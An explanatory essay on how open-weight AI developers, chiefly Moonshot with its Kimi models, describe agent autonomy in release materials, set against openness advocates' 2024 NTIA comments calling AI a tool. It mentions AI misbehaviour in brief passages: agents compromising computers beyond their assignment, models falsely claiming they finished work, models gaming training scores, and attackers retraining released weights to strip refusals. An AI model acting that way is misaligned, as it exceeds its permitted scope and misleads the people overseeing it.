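# How open-weight developers describe their models' autonomy in release materials

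## What do release materials, agents and tools mean here?

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and modify because its developer has released its weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine the model's output. Examples are Moonshot AI's Kimi, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Since 2025 their developers have presented them as agents, meaning systems that plan a task, choose actions and keep working with little supervision. Over the same period, many people who argue to governments for open weights have described AI as a tool whose risks come from how people use it. Comparing the two descriptions requires defining "open", "agent" and "tool", because the documents use each word in more than one sense.

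### Open weights and the documents that come with them

In May 2026 the G7's digital and technology ministers published a non-binding vocabulary for degrees of openness. Its two upper tiers, both called open source, require the training code and either the full training data or a detailed account of it. "Open Weights AI" requires only the weights and the code to run them, under a licence without use restrictions. "Weights Available AI" is the same package under a licence that restricts use. The analyst firm RedMonk, in *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, applied the tiers to 40 models that are not closed. Half were Open Weights AI, half were Weights Available AI, and none reached the upper two tiers. The common term "open-weight" covers both lower tiers.

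Publishing weights is irreversible. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) notes that attackers could train a released model further to remove its refusals, and that OpenAI could then neither add protections nor revoke access. Whoever downloads the weights also chooses the software that runs them, and that choice matters a good deal for supervision.

A release usually comes with several documents that serve different purposes. The launch post is a web page that promotes the model to prospective users and the press, so it leads with the best scores and demonstrations. The technical report explains to other researchers how the developer built the model. For instance, the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes the method that kept training stable and how the team produced artificial training data. It also ranks K2 among the most capable open models to date, so the purposes of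 these documents can overlap. Release notes record what changed between versions.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card as a one- to two-page record of a model's test results, intended uses and out-of-scope uses. It modelled the out-of-scope section on the warning labels on food and toys. The cards were meant for a range of readers, including software developers, policymakers and people affected by a model's decisions.

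In practice, model cards are uneven in what they cover. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on the sharing platform Hugging Face. All but two had a card and 376 had safety-specific fields, but only 106 cards referred to an acceptable-use policy. How much a card covered depended on the developer and had no meaningful link to the model's popularity. Many safety passages were general disclaimers that didn't explain how the developer had tested the model or when its safeguards fail. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a review of 100 cards, found technical categories in over 90% of them, but safety-critical categories often in fewer than half.

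A warning missing from the model card may appear in another release document. *ES-Trace* (2026) compared document types for 26 code-generating models. Standards for model and dataset cards cover fourteen of the topics it checked, but technical papers disclosed the most on ten of those. The study was about ethical sourcing, including emissions, so its result applies to autonomy only by analogy. The result is still a good reason to read a release's documents together before concluding that they omit something.

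### How an agent works through a task

A language model takes in text and produces text. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out that a model by itself cannot edit a file, run a test or remember yesterday's session. A surrounding program, called the harness, supplies those abilities. An agent is a model and harness running together in a loop.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains the loop with a small job for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the code to newcomers. The harness first assembles a prompt containing the user's message, standing instructions, a list of the software the model may request, the current folder, and rules about which folders are writable and when to ask permission.

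The model first outputs some reasoning and a tool call, which is a structured request to run outside software. Here the request is for the command that prints the README. Nothing happens on the computer until the harness runs that command. The harness then adds the README's text to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The model outputs its next request, perhaps a command that writes a diagram into the file, and the harness runs that too.

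The cycle can repeat hundreds of times. It ends when the model outputs only a message to the user, with no tool call. In Bolin's example, the message is that the diagram is there. The user then complains that the diagram is missing the bike shed, and a new turn begins with the whole history attached.

The model chooses each command and ends the run when it judges that the job is done. The harness carries out the commands, keeps the record and enforces the limits. It can also end the run after a set time or number of rounds.

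*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides the harness into eight components, two of which bear directly on supervision. The sandbox is the technical boundary around files, networks and processes. The permission model determines which actions inside that boundary run automatically, which wait for approval and which are forbidden. Either can fail on its own. An agent can delete the wrong files while the sandbox remains intact, and approval rules cannot contain a process that has escaped the sandbox.

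The harness also affects how well the same model performs. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of 50 mobile-software tasks on which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another, though the comparison did not control for computing effort. They also cite a preliminary OpenAI finding that, in one evaluation, a production harness and system prompt could make a model more than a hundred times less likely to compromise computers outside its assignment than a research set-up did. OpenAI calls its gpt-oss document a model card rather than a system card because other people will build the systems in which the models run.

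The line between model and harness is somewhat blurred, because developers now train models using particular harnesses. Much of that training is reinforcement learning. A model first learns to predict text, but ordinary text contains few long sequences of commands, results and corrections. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule grades the attempts (automated tests can do this for code), and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely, so nobody has to write out the correct steps. The Kimi Team ran this training in real and simulated environments, and also used the model's own critiques to score open-ended work. OpenAI taught the gpt-oss models to use a web browser, a Python environment and any functions a developer defines. Someone who downloads the weights therefore gets the learned tendency to pick a next step, but not the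 permission rules of the developer's own harness.

### Two senses of "tool"

A tool in the loop is software that the model can request, such as a terminal, a search engine or a calendar. Developers mean this when they advertise "tool use". "Tool" can also mean the AI itself, as an instrument of its user. Openness advocates rely on this second sense when they ask governments to regulate uses instead of models.

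Both senses of "tool" can appear in one document without contradiction. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system equipped with tools, and later refers to Claude Code, the company's coding agent, as "the tool" that users come to trust. Confusing the two senses would be a mistake, because a high score for tool use is not evidence of whether a model is merely an instrument or something more.

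Subagents complicate this. A lead agent can start a copy of itself, or another model, and give it part of a task. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines a user as whoever issues the initial request, "human or AI", so the lead agent is the subagent's user. The subagent may well be an instrument, but one used directly by other software.

### Agentic is not the same as autonomous

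"Agentic" is the developers' adjective for models trained to work in such a loop. It doesn't specify how much supervision the model gets, so the README job is agentic whether the user approves every command or lets it run unattended. But people often use these terms in ways that imply autonomy. The Kimi Team's definition of agentic intelligence contains the word "autonomously", and *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, includes a scale on which "agent" names the top, fully autonomous level, with the caveat that most AI agents are far from that level.

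Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. They treat it as the developer's decision, separate from both capability and agency. Agency is the capacity to form and carry out an intention, and it grows as an agent gets access to more software. A program that can only call a calculator, but does so all day in the background, has little agency and a lot of autonomy. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Their autonomy scale has five levels, each named after the user's role.

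| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work; the user can edit the plan or take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and acts, and asks the user for preferences and expertise |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only for obstacles, credentials and sign-off on consequential actions |
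| 5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision; the user can read the logs and switch it off |

Neighbouring levels can look alike from outside. Asked for a report on the economic effects of generative AI, a level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the document, while a level 4 agent picks a format and asks only for confirmation. The scale places OpenAI's Operator, which shops and fills in forms on the web, at level 2, so the label "agent" reveals little about how autonomous a product is. Later work has adopted the scale, including *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts companies' in-house agents by risk.

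A level on the scale applies to a whole agent, including its harness and user interface, so the same open-weight model can run at level 1 in one program and at level 5 in another. A developer can describe the autonomy a model is able to sustain, or the autonomy of the developer's own product, but cannot set the level for everyone else who uses the model.

Feng and colleagues add that capability benchmarks alone are not enough to place an agent on the scale. They propose a test in which the agent starts with no human help and gets more each round until it succeeds. This test does not quite fit their definition, because it measures the least help an agent needs, and a developer may design an agent to seek more.

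### What the benchmarks measure

Three benchmarks recur in release materials as evidence of agentic ability. SWE-bench Verified measures whether a model can change an existing codebase so that new tests pass and, as OpenAI describes the design, nothing that worked before breaks. It consists of 500 Python tasks, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). Tau2-bench, which Barres and Dong (2025) introduced in *τ²-Bench*, measures whether an agent can resolve customer-service cases while a simulated customer also acts on the shared system. Terminal-Bench measures how well models operate in real command-line environments, according to Sawers (2026) in *OpenAI moves beyond SWE-bench Verified as coding benchmarks saturate*.

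OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called the benchmark increasingly contaminated and recommended a successor. Tau2-bench comes closest to including a user. According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), its airline and retail cases count as solved only if the agent has told the customer what they need to know and left the database in the correct state. Barres and Dong found that performance drops significantly when agents have to guide a user instead of working alone, so less supervision is not always harder.

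### Six questions for every release

The same six questions, put to each release, make the documents comparable.

1. What is the subject of the verbs? "The model fixes the bug" and "developers fix bugs with the model" can describe the same run of the loop, and they credit different parties with the work.

2. Who sets the goal? Usually a person does, in the opening instruction. With subagents, a model writes some of the instructions as well.

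3. Who chooses the steps? Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, from December 2024, draws the line between workflows, in which a programmer has laid down the path in advance, and agents, in which the model directs its own process.

4. How long does the model run unattended? "Hours" is ambiguous. The evaluator METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half the time, tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. That is a measure of difficulty. Anthropic measured running time in Claude Code around the turn of 2026 and found a median turn of about 45 seconds, with even the 99.9th percentile at roughly 42 minutes.

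5. Where does a human approve? An approval step in the harness does not guarantee that anyone uses it. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, yet Anthropic found that newer users let everything through automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with some 750 sessions behind them in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns against 5%, so they had changed their way of supervising and not simply given it up.

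6. What limits are stated? These include uses the developer rules out, known failures, and conditions such as a sandbox or a maximum number of rounds. A limit that only the developer's own harness enforces is advice to anyone who runs the weights in a different one.

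## What do openness advocates claim when they call AI a tool?

Openness advocates often call AI a tool, but few of their submissions to the US government depend on the word. In a large 2024 consultation on open model weights, they mainly argued that open weights help competition and research, and that one more release adds little risk. They barely mentioned agents. The plainest statement that AI is a tool came from Meta, in an answer about copyright.

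### The NTIA consultation of 2024

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order requiring the Commerce Department to consult the public on powerful models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) handled the consultation. Its February 2024 request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, contains nine questions on the meaning of "open", the risks of open weights compared with closed ones, the benefits, technical safeguards, law and business, and how to plan as the technology changes.

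None of the nine questions in the request is about agents. One part covers how state or non-state actors could use the weights to create security risks, which treats the people using a model as the source of danger. The request also uses US law's definition of AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives", so respondents started from a text in which people supply the goals. Respondents could still discuss autonomy, because the request lists "failures of effective oversight" alongside misuse as a possible cause of harm.

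NTIA (2024) counted 332 written comments in early April. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, gives 362 in its roundup *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*, perhaps because it used a later count.

Many respondents had a stake in the outcome. Meta had released its open-weight model Llama 2 the year before, and Hugging Face runs the main platform for sharing such models. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) disclosed in a later submission on science policy, *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025), that it is a leading investor in open-source AI developers. According to the Open Source Initiative's roundup, a16z told NTIA in 2024 to be wary of general claims about the risks of open models, especially from AI companies seeking shelter from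 competition.

NTIA published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024. According to a Benton Institute summary of the same title, the report mainly recommends that the government build up its ability to monitor risks but not immediately restrict open weights. This is roughly what the advocates wanted on the central question.

### Where the word "tool" carries the argument

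"AI tools" often just means software, and the argument doesn't depend on the phrase. For example, Chilson and Whitehair (2024) work at the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies. In *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA)*, they mention that the institute is building "AI tools" on an open model because it is cheap. OpenAI (2024) uses "tools" for ways of releasing a model, not the model itself, when it describes open releases and paid online access as "tools for achieving beneficial AI".

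In a few passages, the argument depends on AI being a tool. Meta (2024) calls generative AI "a tool" and groups it with the printing press, the camera and the computer. From this the company concludes that people are responsible for how they use it, and that copyright law should treat a model like other neutral products, such as photo-editing software.

Meta made the camera comparison while answering a question about intellectual property and licences, where the issue is who made a picture or a text, not whether a model can plan and act with little supervision. Anyone who quotes the comparison as Meta's position on autonomy reads too much into it, although the sentence about responsibility does refer to "any tool".

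Chilson and Whitehair use the word "tool" in a passage about enforcement. They recommend "targeting bad actors, not the tools they use", and they base their view of whom the law should punish on that distinction.

These passages combine up to four claims: that AI has no goals of its own, that responsibility lies with the user, that law should govern uses and not models, and that open release adds little marginal risk. Someone can accept any of the last three without accepting the first.

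### "AI has no goals of its own"

Meta's camera comparison comes closest to this claim. Meta argues that the person using a generative model writes the prompts that determine the content, then decides what to do with the result, much as a photographer chooses the settings and the subject. On this account, every purpose in the process belongs to a person. That is roughly what "AI is a tool" means, so the claim holds only if AI is a tool.

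The comparison to a camera was imperfect even for the chatbots of 2024. Elsewhere in the same submission, Meta argues that American leadership in open models will spread US values, because developers around the world will build on models whose training data reflects those values. Castro (2024), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, likewise asks whether future open models will reflect US values. Such values can be tendencies in a model's output without being goals, so Meta's two positions are compatible. But if training shapes the output that much, the user's prompt doesn't determine it alone, and the output reflects the developer's outlook much more than a photograph reflects the camera maker's.

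Openness advocates can also make their case without calling AI a tool. The letter from the Open Source Initiative (2024) quotes the OECD's definition of an AI system, which includes "explicit or implicit objectives" without requiring that humans define them. Under that definition, systems also differ in their autonomy after deployment. The Open Source Initiative quotes it to explain what its planned definition of open-source AI would cover, and does not use it to argue anything about agents. Still, the letter defends openness while using a broader definition than the one in NTIA's request.

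Openness advocates who call AI a tool claim that it has no goals of its own, which doesn't address who chooses the steps. When a user asks Codex for a diagram in a README, the user supplies the goal and the model picks the commands. A developer can advertise that kind of independence without contradicting the claim.

### "Responsibility lies with the user"

Meta uses the camera comparison to argue that users are responsible for the choices they make. Chilson and Whitehair start instead from the moral principle that individuals should be responsible for their own acts and not for those of others. They also argue that penalising whoever broke the law discourages the bad behaviour without affecting beneficial uses.

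It is less clear who "the user" is. Meta lists four parties: the company that trains a model, the developers who adapt it, the deployers who put it into service and the end-users who interact with it. Meta wants responsibility clearly divided among them. Chilson and Whitehair give the example of a lender that uses a model to discriminate against racial minorities. That lender is a business deploying the model on other people, so it hardly resembles a photographer with a camera.

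Other respondents assigned responsibility differently. In the Open Source Initiative's roundup, the software company Databricks puts the obligations on the deployer, while the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade body, calls risk management a responsibility shared along the whole chain. For someone harmed by an AI product, it matters a great deal whether "the user" means the individual using it or the company that sold the service.

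Meta's version of the claim depends on AI being a tool, because Meta bases users' responsibility on their control of the model. That reasoning fails if the model chose a harmful step that the user never saw. A legislature could still make the user liable, as employers can be liable for what their employees do at work. But it would need a different reason, such as that the user is best placed to prevent the harm or pay for it.

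### "Law should govern uses, not models"

Chilson and Whitehair give the fullest argument for regulating uses of AI rather than models, and it is mainly about what regulators can know. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology and that all the risks NTIA named would arise when somebody uses a model. Nobody can list the possible uses in advance, they say, and regulators have the best information about harms and remedies at the point of use. They conclude that a rule on the model itself would be indirect at best and could do damage. They add that many harms are already illegal whatever technology causes them, and that a rule about uses treats open and closed models alike.

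Chilson and Whitehair compare AI to electricity. To stop people from burning down their houses with home repairs, governments license electricians, set product standards and let injured people sue, rather than limit power generation. Governments do regulate power stations and grids, but to address the risks and economics of generating and transmitting power. Chilson and Whitehair likewise think regulation at the model level should deal with the direct risks of developing models. They expect it to be light, because training a model is physically safer than running a grid.

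Castro also argues that rules on developing and sharing models can make open-source work impossible, particularly when a project has no central developer to comply with them. He would rather have the Department of Transportation write safety rules for autonomous vehicles than have the government regulate image recognition in general, which has thousands of uses. Meta argues that law tied to a fast-changing technology will soon be out of date, and would prefer that regulation focus on "end-use".

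Castro's example shows that this claim does not depend on AI being a tool. A regulator can set rules for a driverless car at the point of use even though the car is not a tool its passenger controls. The argument requires only that the danger depends mostly on the setting and regulators can judge settings better than they can judge models.

OpenAI's comment raises a serious objection about enforcement. Punishing bad users works only if someone can find them. OpenAI and Microsoft had disrupted state-linked hackers who were abusing GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 through OpenAI's service. OpenAI points out that if the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without contacting the developer.

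OpenAI wanted developers of models costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more to assess catastrophic risks before any release, open or closed. It would have exempted cheaper models because the assessment could use much of a small developer's budget.

The two sides are partly thinking of different harms. Chilson and Whitehair list injury, property damage, fraud, discrimination and damage to reputation, which courts have long experience of redressing. OpenAI was concerned with catastrophes that no court could put right, though it admitted that the evidence neither ruled these out nor showed them to be imminent. The case for regulating only uses is strong for the harms courts can redress and much weaker for catastrophes, whether or not AI is a tool.

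### "Open release adds little marginal risk"

Researchers at Stanford and Princeton asked NTIA to judge open models by their marginal risk, which Stanford HAI (2024) defines as how much they increase risk relative to closed models or existing technologies such as search engines. By this reasoning, a restriction does good only if it prevents harm that would not happen anyway through those alternatives.

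Castro gives the example of a language model that explains how to build a bomb. This sounds like a national security threat, but Castro argues that similar information is already on the internet, and that it would be inconsistent to treat the model differently from a search engine that finds it. Castro wants the government to focus on cases where open models make people significantly better at dangerous tasks than closed ones do. Even a new risk, in Castro's view, may call for a response other than restricting the technology. When bank robbers used cars to escape, the government strengthened law enforcement rather than banning cars.

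Meta uses the example of phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to steal passwords or install malicious code. Criminals wrote such emails long before language models existed, and the emails do damage only when a recipient acts on them. Meta argues that the best defences are therefore on the recipient's side, such as a second login step, because they work no matter who or what wrote the email. Restricting models would have drawbacks and prevent little phishing, and models can also help detect it.

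The same method can produce evidence against openness. Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024), in *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute*, support open models and recommend studying marginal risk, but they name computer-generated images of child sexual abuse as one area where open models have caused measurable harm. They call the harm grave and concede that nobody has a decisive solution. Hugging Face (2024) ranks non-consensual intimate imagery as the most serious and pressing risk of new models. It considers the added risk of open weights less certain for voice cloning, since hosted services can do equal harm.

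OpenAI also assessed marginal risk, citing its finding that GPT-4 posed no significant marginal risk in creating biological threats. The dispute is therefore more about the baseline than the method. Meta stresses that closed models leak, get stolen and have safeguards that fail, which makes open models look only slightly riskier. The difference looks larger in OpenAI's account, which stresses that a company can monitor its own service and cut off attackers. Hugging Face takes a middle position, that open weights can be riskier than a hosted model if, among other conditions, the hosted model's safeguards withstand simple attempts to bypass them.

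This argument does not depend on AI being a tool. An analyst could ask how much risk releasing an autonomous agent adds when closed ones already exist. The answer would depend heavily on the release date, because each release changes what is already available when the next one comes out.

### Defending openness without the tool claim

Several respondents defended open models with arguments that do not depend on AI being only a tool. The Open Source Initiative argues from the freedom to use, study, modify and share software. It uses "autonomy" to mean people's control over their own technology, which it says open source gives them. In its letter, the Initiative also concedes that openness does not automatically make a system ethical, and that there is an "ongoing tension" between being open and being safe.

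Trivedi and Meysenburg support openness for the sake of public accountability, competition and control by local communities, but they also want common transparency and accountability rules for all foundation models, large models that others can adapt to many purposes. Hugging Face supports openness because it helps research and independent testing. Outsiders need the weights to measure a model's energy use or study what it has memorised, and the provider of an online service can change the model without notice. The company wants policy to target use cases, but it also wants developers to build in safety from the start, for example by choosing training data carefully.

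Mozilla joined the Center for Democracy and Technology in a letter that nearly fifty organisations and scholars supported. In the text Chilson and Whitehair quote, the signatories credit openness with advancing innovation, competition and research, protecting civil and human rights, and ensuring safety and security. They also argue from marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add to what already exists. In a passage Trivedi and Meysenburg quote, they ask NTIA to compare disinformation made with open models against disinformation made with closed models and "existing tools like Photoshop", where "tools" refers to the older software.

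Chilson and Whitehair, who call AI a tool, also argue that the First Amendment protects publishing weights. They rely on a 1996 federal court ruling on encryption software, which compared code to the roll of a player piano. The roll is protected expression even though it directs the instrument itself and not a musician. By analogy, weights are instructions to a computer. This argument applies equally well if the AI acts on its own.

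Castro draws a practical lesson from the same history. In the 1990s, US restrictions on exports of strong encryption hurt American users and businesses without keeping the technology from bad actors.

| Submission | What should regulation cover? | Main grounds | Does "tool" carry an argument? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Uses, with common technical standards | US leadership, outside scrutiny, marginal risk | Yes, on copyright and responsibility |
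| Chilson and Whitehair | Uses, mostly after harm occurs | Limits of regulators' knowledge, free speech | Yes, on whom to punish |
| Castro | Specific high-risk uses | Relative risk, the encryption precedent | Not the word, though the car comparison is close |
| Hugging Face | Use cases, plus safe development practices | Research and independent testing | No |
| Trivedi and Meysenburg | All foundation models, open or closed | Accountability, competition | No |
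| Open Source Initiative | No scheme proposed | Users' freedom and control | No |
| OpenAI | The most expensive models, before release | Experience with staged release and misuse | No |

### Are open weights like open-source software?

Much of the case for openness draws on the success of open-source software, and NTIA asked how far the analogy holds. Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, accepts in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (2024) that open weights bring some of the benefits of open-source software, but points to important distinctions between the two.

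Some of the respondents most favourable to openness also saw limits to the analogy. The Open Source Initiative writes that AI models "are not just code" and that its own software definition does not cover them. Data, hardware and training all influence how a model behaves, and it is unclear what would count as the source code. Meta concedes that problems in an open model can be harder to fix, because the developer can't issue patches as it can for traditional software. Hugging Face defends the analogy more strongly, arguing that in most cases the risks resemble those of any other part of a software system and depend just as much on context.

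OpenAI concluded that, because others can modify open weights, a developer should test the versions of a model that a malicious party could feasibly create, including through further training, as well as the released version. OpenAI's gpt-oss model card later relied on this position. OpenAI added that if a future model proved severely dangerous, its developer might have to delay its release until society had strengthened its defences.

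This disagreement has limited bearing on the claim that AI is a tool, because a tool that its owner can rebuild is still a tool. But the more downloaders can change how a model tends to behave, the less the developer's description of its behaviour applies to the versions in circulation.

### Agents in the submissions

Meta's submission uses the word "agent" in a passage on how soon open models catch up with closed ones. Among the variables, the company notes that deploying "a highly complex agent" is very different from deploying a text summariser. It doesn't discuss how agents would affect the camera comparison.

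OpenAI's comment lists "autonomous operation" among the high-risk areas in which the company tests its models, alongside cyberattacks, persuasion and weapons of mass destruction. This treats autonomy as a capability that could make a model dangerous to release, but the comment does not develop the point. Chilson and Whitehair, Castro and Hugging Face do not discuss AI agents, except that Castro discusses self-driving cars.

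Later documents focus more on national competition. When the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy took submissions for a national AI Action Plan in 2025, a16z ended the summary of its recommendations with the aim of keeping the United States the world's AI leader for generations, an aim that does not depend on whether AI is a tool.

In 2026 Hugging Face, IBM, Dell, a16z and others signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter supporting open-weight AI. The signatories accept that unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models are a legitimate concern, but they ask for targeted legal and commercial remedies instead of sweeping restrictions on techniques that matter for innovation. Their reasoning resembles the third claim, since they want the law to target unlawful conduct while protecting the method.

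*Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, a policy post a16z published the same year, describes AI differently. It reports that 80% of developers building with "open source tools" use Chinese ones, but again uses the word "tools" casually. It treats open models as infrastructure and warns that whoever supplies that infrastructure can influence the incentives and norms of everything built on it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of a neutral instrument whose effects depend only on the user, though the post doesn't attribute any goals to the model.

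Both 2026 documents discuss open weights in general, not agents, so they are an imperfect match for launch posts that advertise hours of unattended work. The 2024 submissions are a worse match because they predate Kimi K2 and gpt-oss by more than a year. Differences between those submissions and the release materials may reflect changes in the models more than changes in the advocates' opinions.

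## How does Moonshot describe the autonomy of its Kimi models?

In July 2025 Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, advertised a Kimi model that planned a trip in 17 tool calls. By July 2026 it was advertising one that designed a chip in a 48-hour autonomous run. In both cases a person supplies the goal and the tools, and the model does almost everything else. Moonshot supports the later claims mainly with demonstrations that it selected and largely checked itself, and its own benchmark tables show the models failing many tasks.

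### K2: a model that "acts"

In its July 2025 launch post, *Kimi K2*, Moonshot describes a model that "does not just answer; it acts". The post gives one line to the user's role, which is to provide tools and describe the task. The user doesn't have to write a workflow. After that, Kimi is the subject of nearly every verb: it works out how to use the tools, decides what actions to take, edits files and runs commands.

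The technical report, also titled *Kimi K2*, defines agentic intelligence as "the capabilities for models to autonomously perceive, plan, reason, and act" in complex, changing environments. This is stricter than the slogan, since a program that follows a fixed script acts but doesn't plan. The definition doesn't mention who sets the goal or approves the steps, so it is unclear how closely a person could supervise a model before it stopped counting as agentic.

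When Moonshot released K2, it said it was still developing the features that would connect the model to outside services in Kimi's web and mobile apps. It also wrote that a general agent needs extended thinking and vision. K2 lacked both, and Moonshot planned to add them.

### Who decided what in the London concert plan?

In one example, the launch post *Kimi K2* describes the model planning a trip to London to see Coldplay in 2025 in 17 tool calls, using web search, a calendar, Gmail, flights, Airbnb and restaurant bookings.

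The user decided on a trip to see a particular band in a particular city, and gave K2 access to an email account and a calendar. K2 decided how to proceed and when it had enough information to stop. A sensible order would be to look up the concert dates, compare them with the calendar and then search for flights, using each result to narrow the next request. Under Moonshot's description, nobody set that order in advance.

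Some of those choices shape the trip itself. A plan has to name specific flights and a place to stay, and choosing them means trading price against comfort and time. Unless the user stated a preference, the model made that trade-off.

It is not clear whether K2 booked anything. Moonshot writes that K2 "crafted the plan", which suggests a proposal, but the list of services ends with restaurant bookings. The post doesn't mention the user approving any step. On the five-level scale of Feng and colleagues, an agent that prepares everything and asks before paying is at about level 4, and one that pays without asking is at level 5. Both agents could make the same first dozen calls and differ only in the last few, and in whether the harness let a payment through.

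Other examples in the post vary in the same way. K2 analysed salary data with 16 calls to a Python environment, changing nothing outside the session. It built a website on the academic genealogy of Stanford's language researchers with 25 calls, two of which deployed the site. In a coding example, it ran tests, read the logs when tests failed and revised the program until every test passed. The terminal in these demonstrations shows only a summary of each run, which is much less than a supervisor would need.

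### How did Moonshot train K2 to choose steps?

Ordinary text contains few agent-like sequences, so the Kimi Team generated tens of thousands of examples of tool use. *Kimi K2* describes this process in three stages.

The team first collected more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software. It then had language models invent over 20,000 more, starting from broad fields such as financial trading and robot control and dividing each into narrower applications.

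Next, the team created thousands of agents by combining different sets of tools with different standing instructions, and wrote tasks for each agent with the help of models. Each task had a rubric that specified what counted as success, the expected pattern of tool use, and what to check along the way.

In the third stage, the agents attempted the tasks. A language model simulated the user, with a made-up personality and style of speaking. Another program simulated the tools, tracked the changes made by earlier calls, and sometimes returned a partial failure for the agent to handle. A judge model then compared each attempt with the rubric, and the team kept only the attempts that passed. The team trained K2 to imitate these attempts before starting reinforcement learning.

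K2 therefore practised with a software user that replied to it, as well as on its own. The judge and most of the tools were also software. The team acknowledges that simulations are imperfect, and for programming it added real sandboxes that ran code and tests. More than 10,000 of these sandboxes could run at once.

During reinforcement learning, Moonshot scored tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems and bug fixes with known tests, by checking those answers. For instruction-following tasks, it also checked whether the model falsely claimed to have done what the user asked. This check matters for autonomy because an agent's last message is often all that its user reads.

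Open-ended tasks lack checkable answers, so K2 partly scored its own work. It produced several answers to a prompt, then acted as critic and ranked them by comparing pairs against rubrics. Some rubrics expressed general values, some aimed to stop the model from gaming the score, and human annotators wrote others for particular situations. The critic could weigh most of the rubrics against its own leanings. The team kept retraining the critic on tasks with checkable answers to keep its judgement accurate.

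In the launch post, Moonshot presents this kind of learning as a way for models to get past the limits of human data and surpass human abilities. The technical report describes a larger role for people, who wrote the first safety prompts and some of the instructions and rubrics. The critic first learned to judge from collections of preference data. K2 practised finding the steps on its own, but people, or models following people's instructions, had already defined success.

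Moonshot makes the same point about training in its material for OK Computer, an agent product built on K2. The company says it trained K2 into a "native Agent" proficient with more than 20 tools, according to a translation in AI Agent Index's *Kimi OK Computer*. "Native" here means that the skill comes from training the model rather than from a workflow a programmer built around it.

K2 scored 65.8 on SWE-bench Verified and 66.1 on Tau2-bench, according to *Kimi K2*. Claude 4 Opus scored 72.5 and 67.6, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 54.6 and 54.4, all without extended thinking. K2 also scored 76.5 on ACEBench, another test of tool use, and 47.3 on a multilingual version of SWE-bench. These were strong results for an open-weight model in mid-2025. However, K2 failed about a third of the customer-service cases in Tau2-bench, although Moonshot says in its launch post that the model "gets the job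 done".

### K2 Thinking: hundreds of calls in a row

Moonshot added extended reasoning in November 2025 with K2 Thinking. In the announcement, quoted by TestingCatalog (2025), Moonshot claims the model can make up to 200 to 300 sequential tool calls "without human interference". The K2 post had counted the calls in particular examples, while this claim describes the model's general capability. It also mentions human involvement explicitly, and the word "interference" implies that a person who steps in is disrupting the work, though that may just be loose phrasing.

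Pandaily's *Kimi Releases K2 Thinking* describes the idea behind the release as "model-as-agent", meaning the model itself combines long reasoning with tool use, though it still needs a harness to carry out its tool requests.

The number of tool calls is a rough measure of autonomy. Three hundred quick web searches might take a few minutes, while one call that starts a large computation might take hours. The count does show that the model can keep working toward a goal through many results, which is where a chain of dependent steps tends to fail. K2 Thinking scored 71.3 on SWE-bench Verified and 60.2 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web.

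### K2.5: training a model to direct subagents

With K2.5, in early 2026, Moonshot began advertising a model that manages other agents. In its launch post, *Kimi K2.5*, the company claims that the model can "self-direct" a swarm of up to 100 subagents making up to 1,500 tool calls, without predefined subagents or workflows. Simon Willison, who writes a blog on language models, takes "self-directed" to mean that the model is better at long sequences of tool calls and has been trained to divide up tasks.

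Moonshot AI's *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm* explains the motive for Agent Swarm with a story about a woman writing a Python program that has Kimi check the news, query market data and look further if certain conditions hold. At line one hundred she realises she is building a multi-agent system by hand. Moonshot then asks why models can't decide for themselves when to work in parallel, "whom to hire" and how to delegate. On this account, the model designs the workflow, which was the programmer's job, and also does the work within it.

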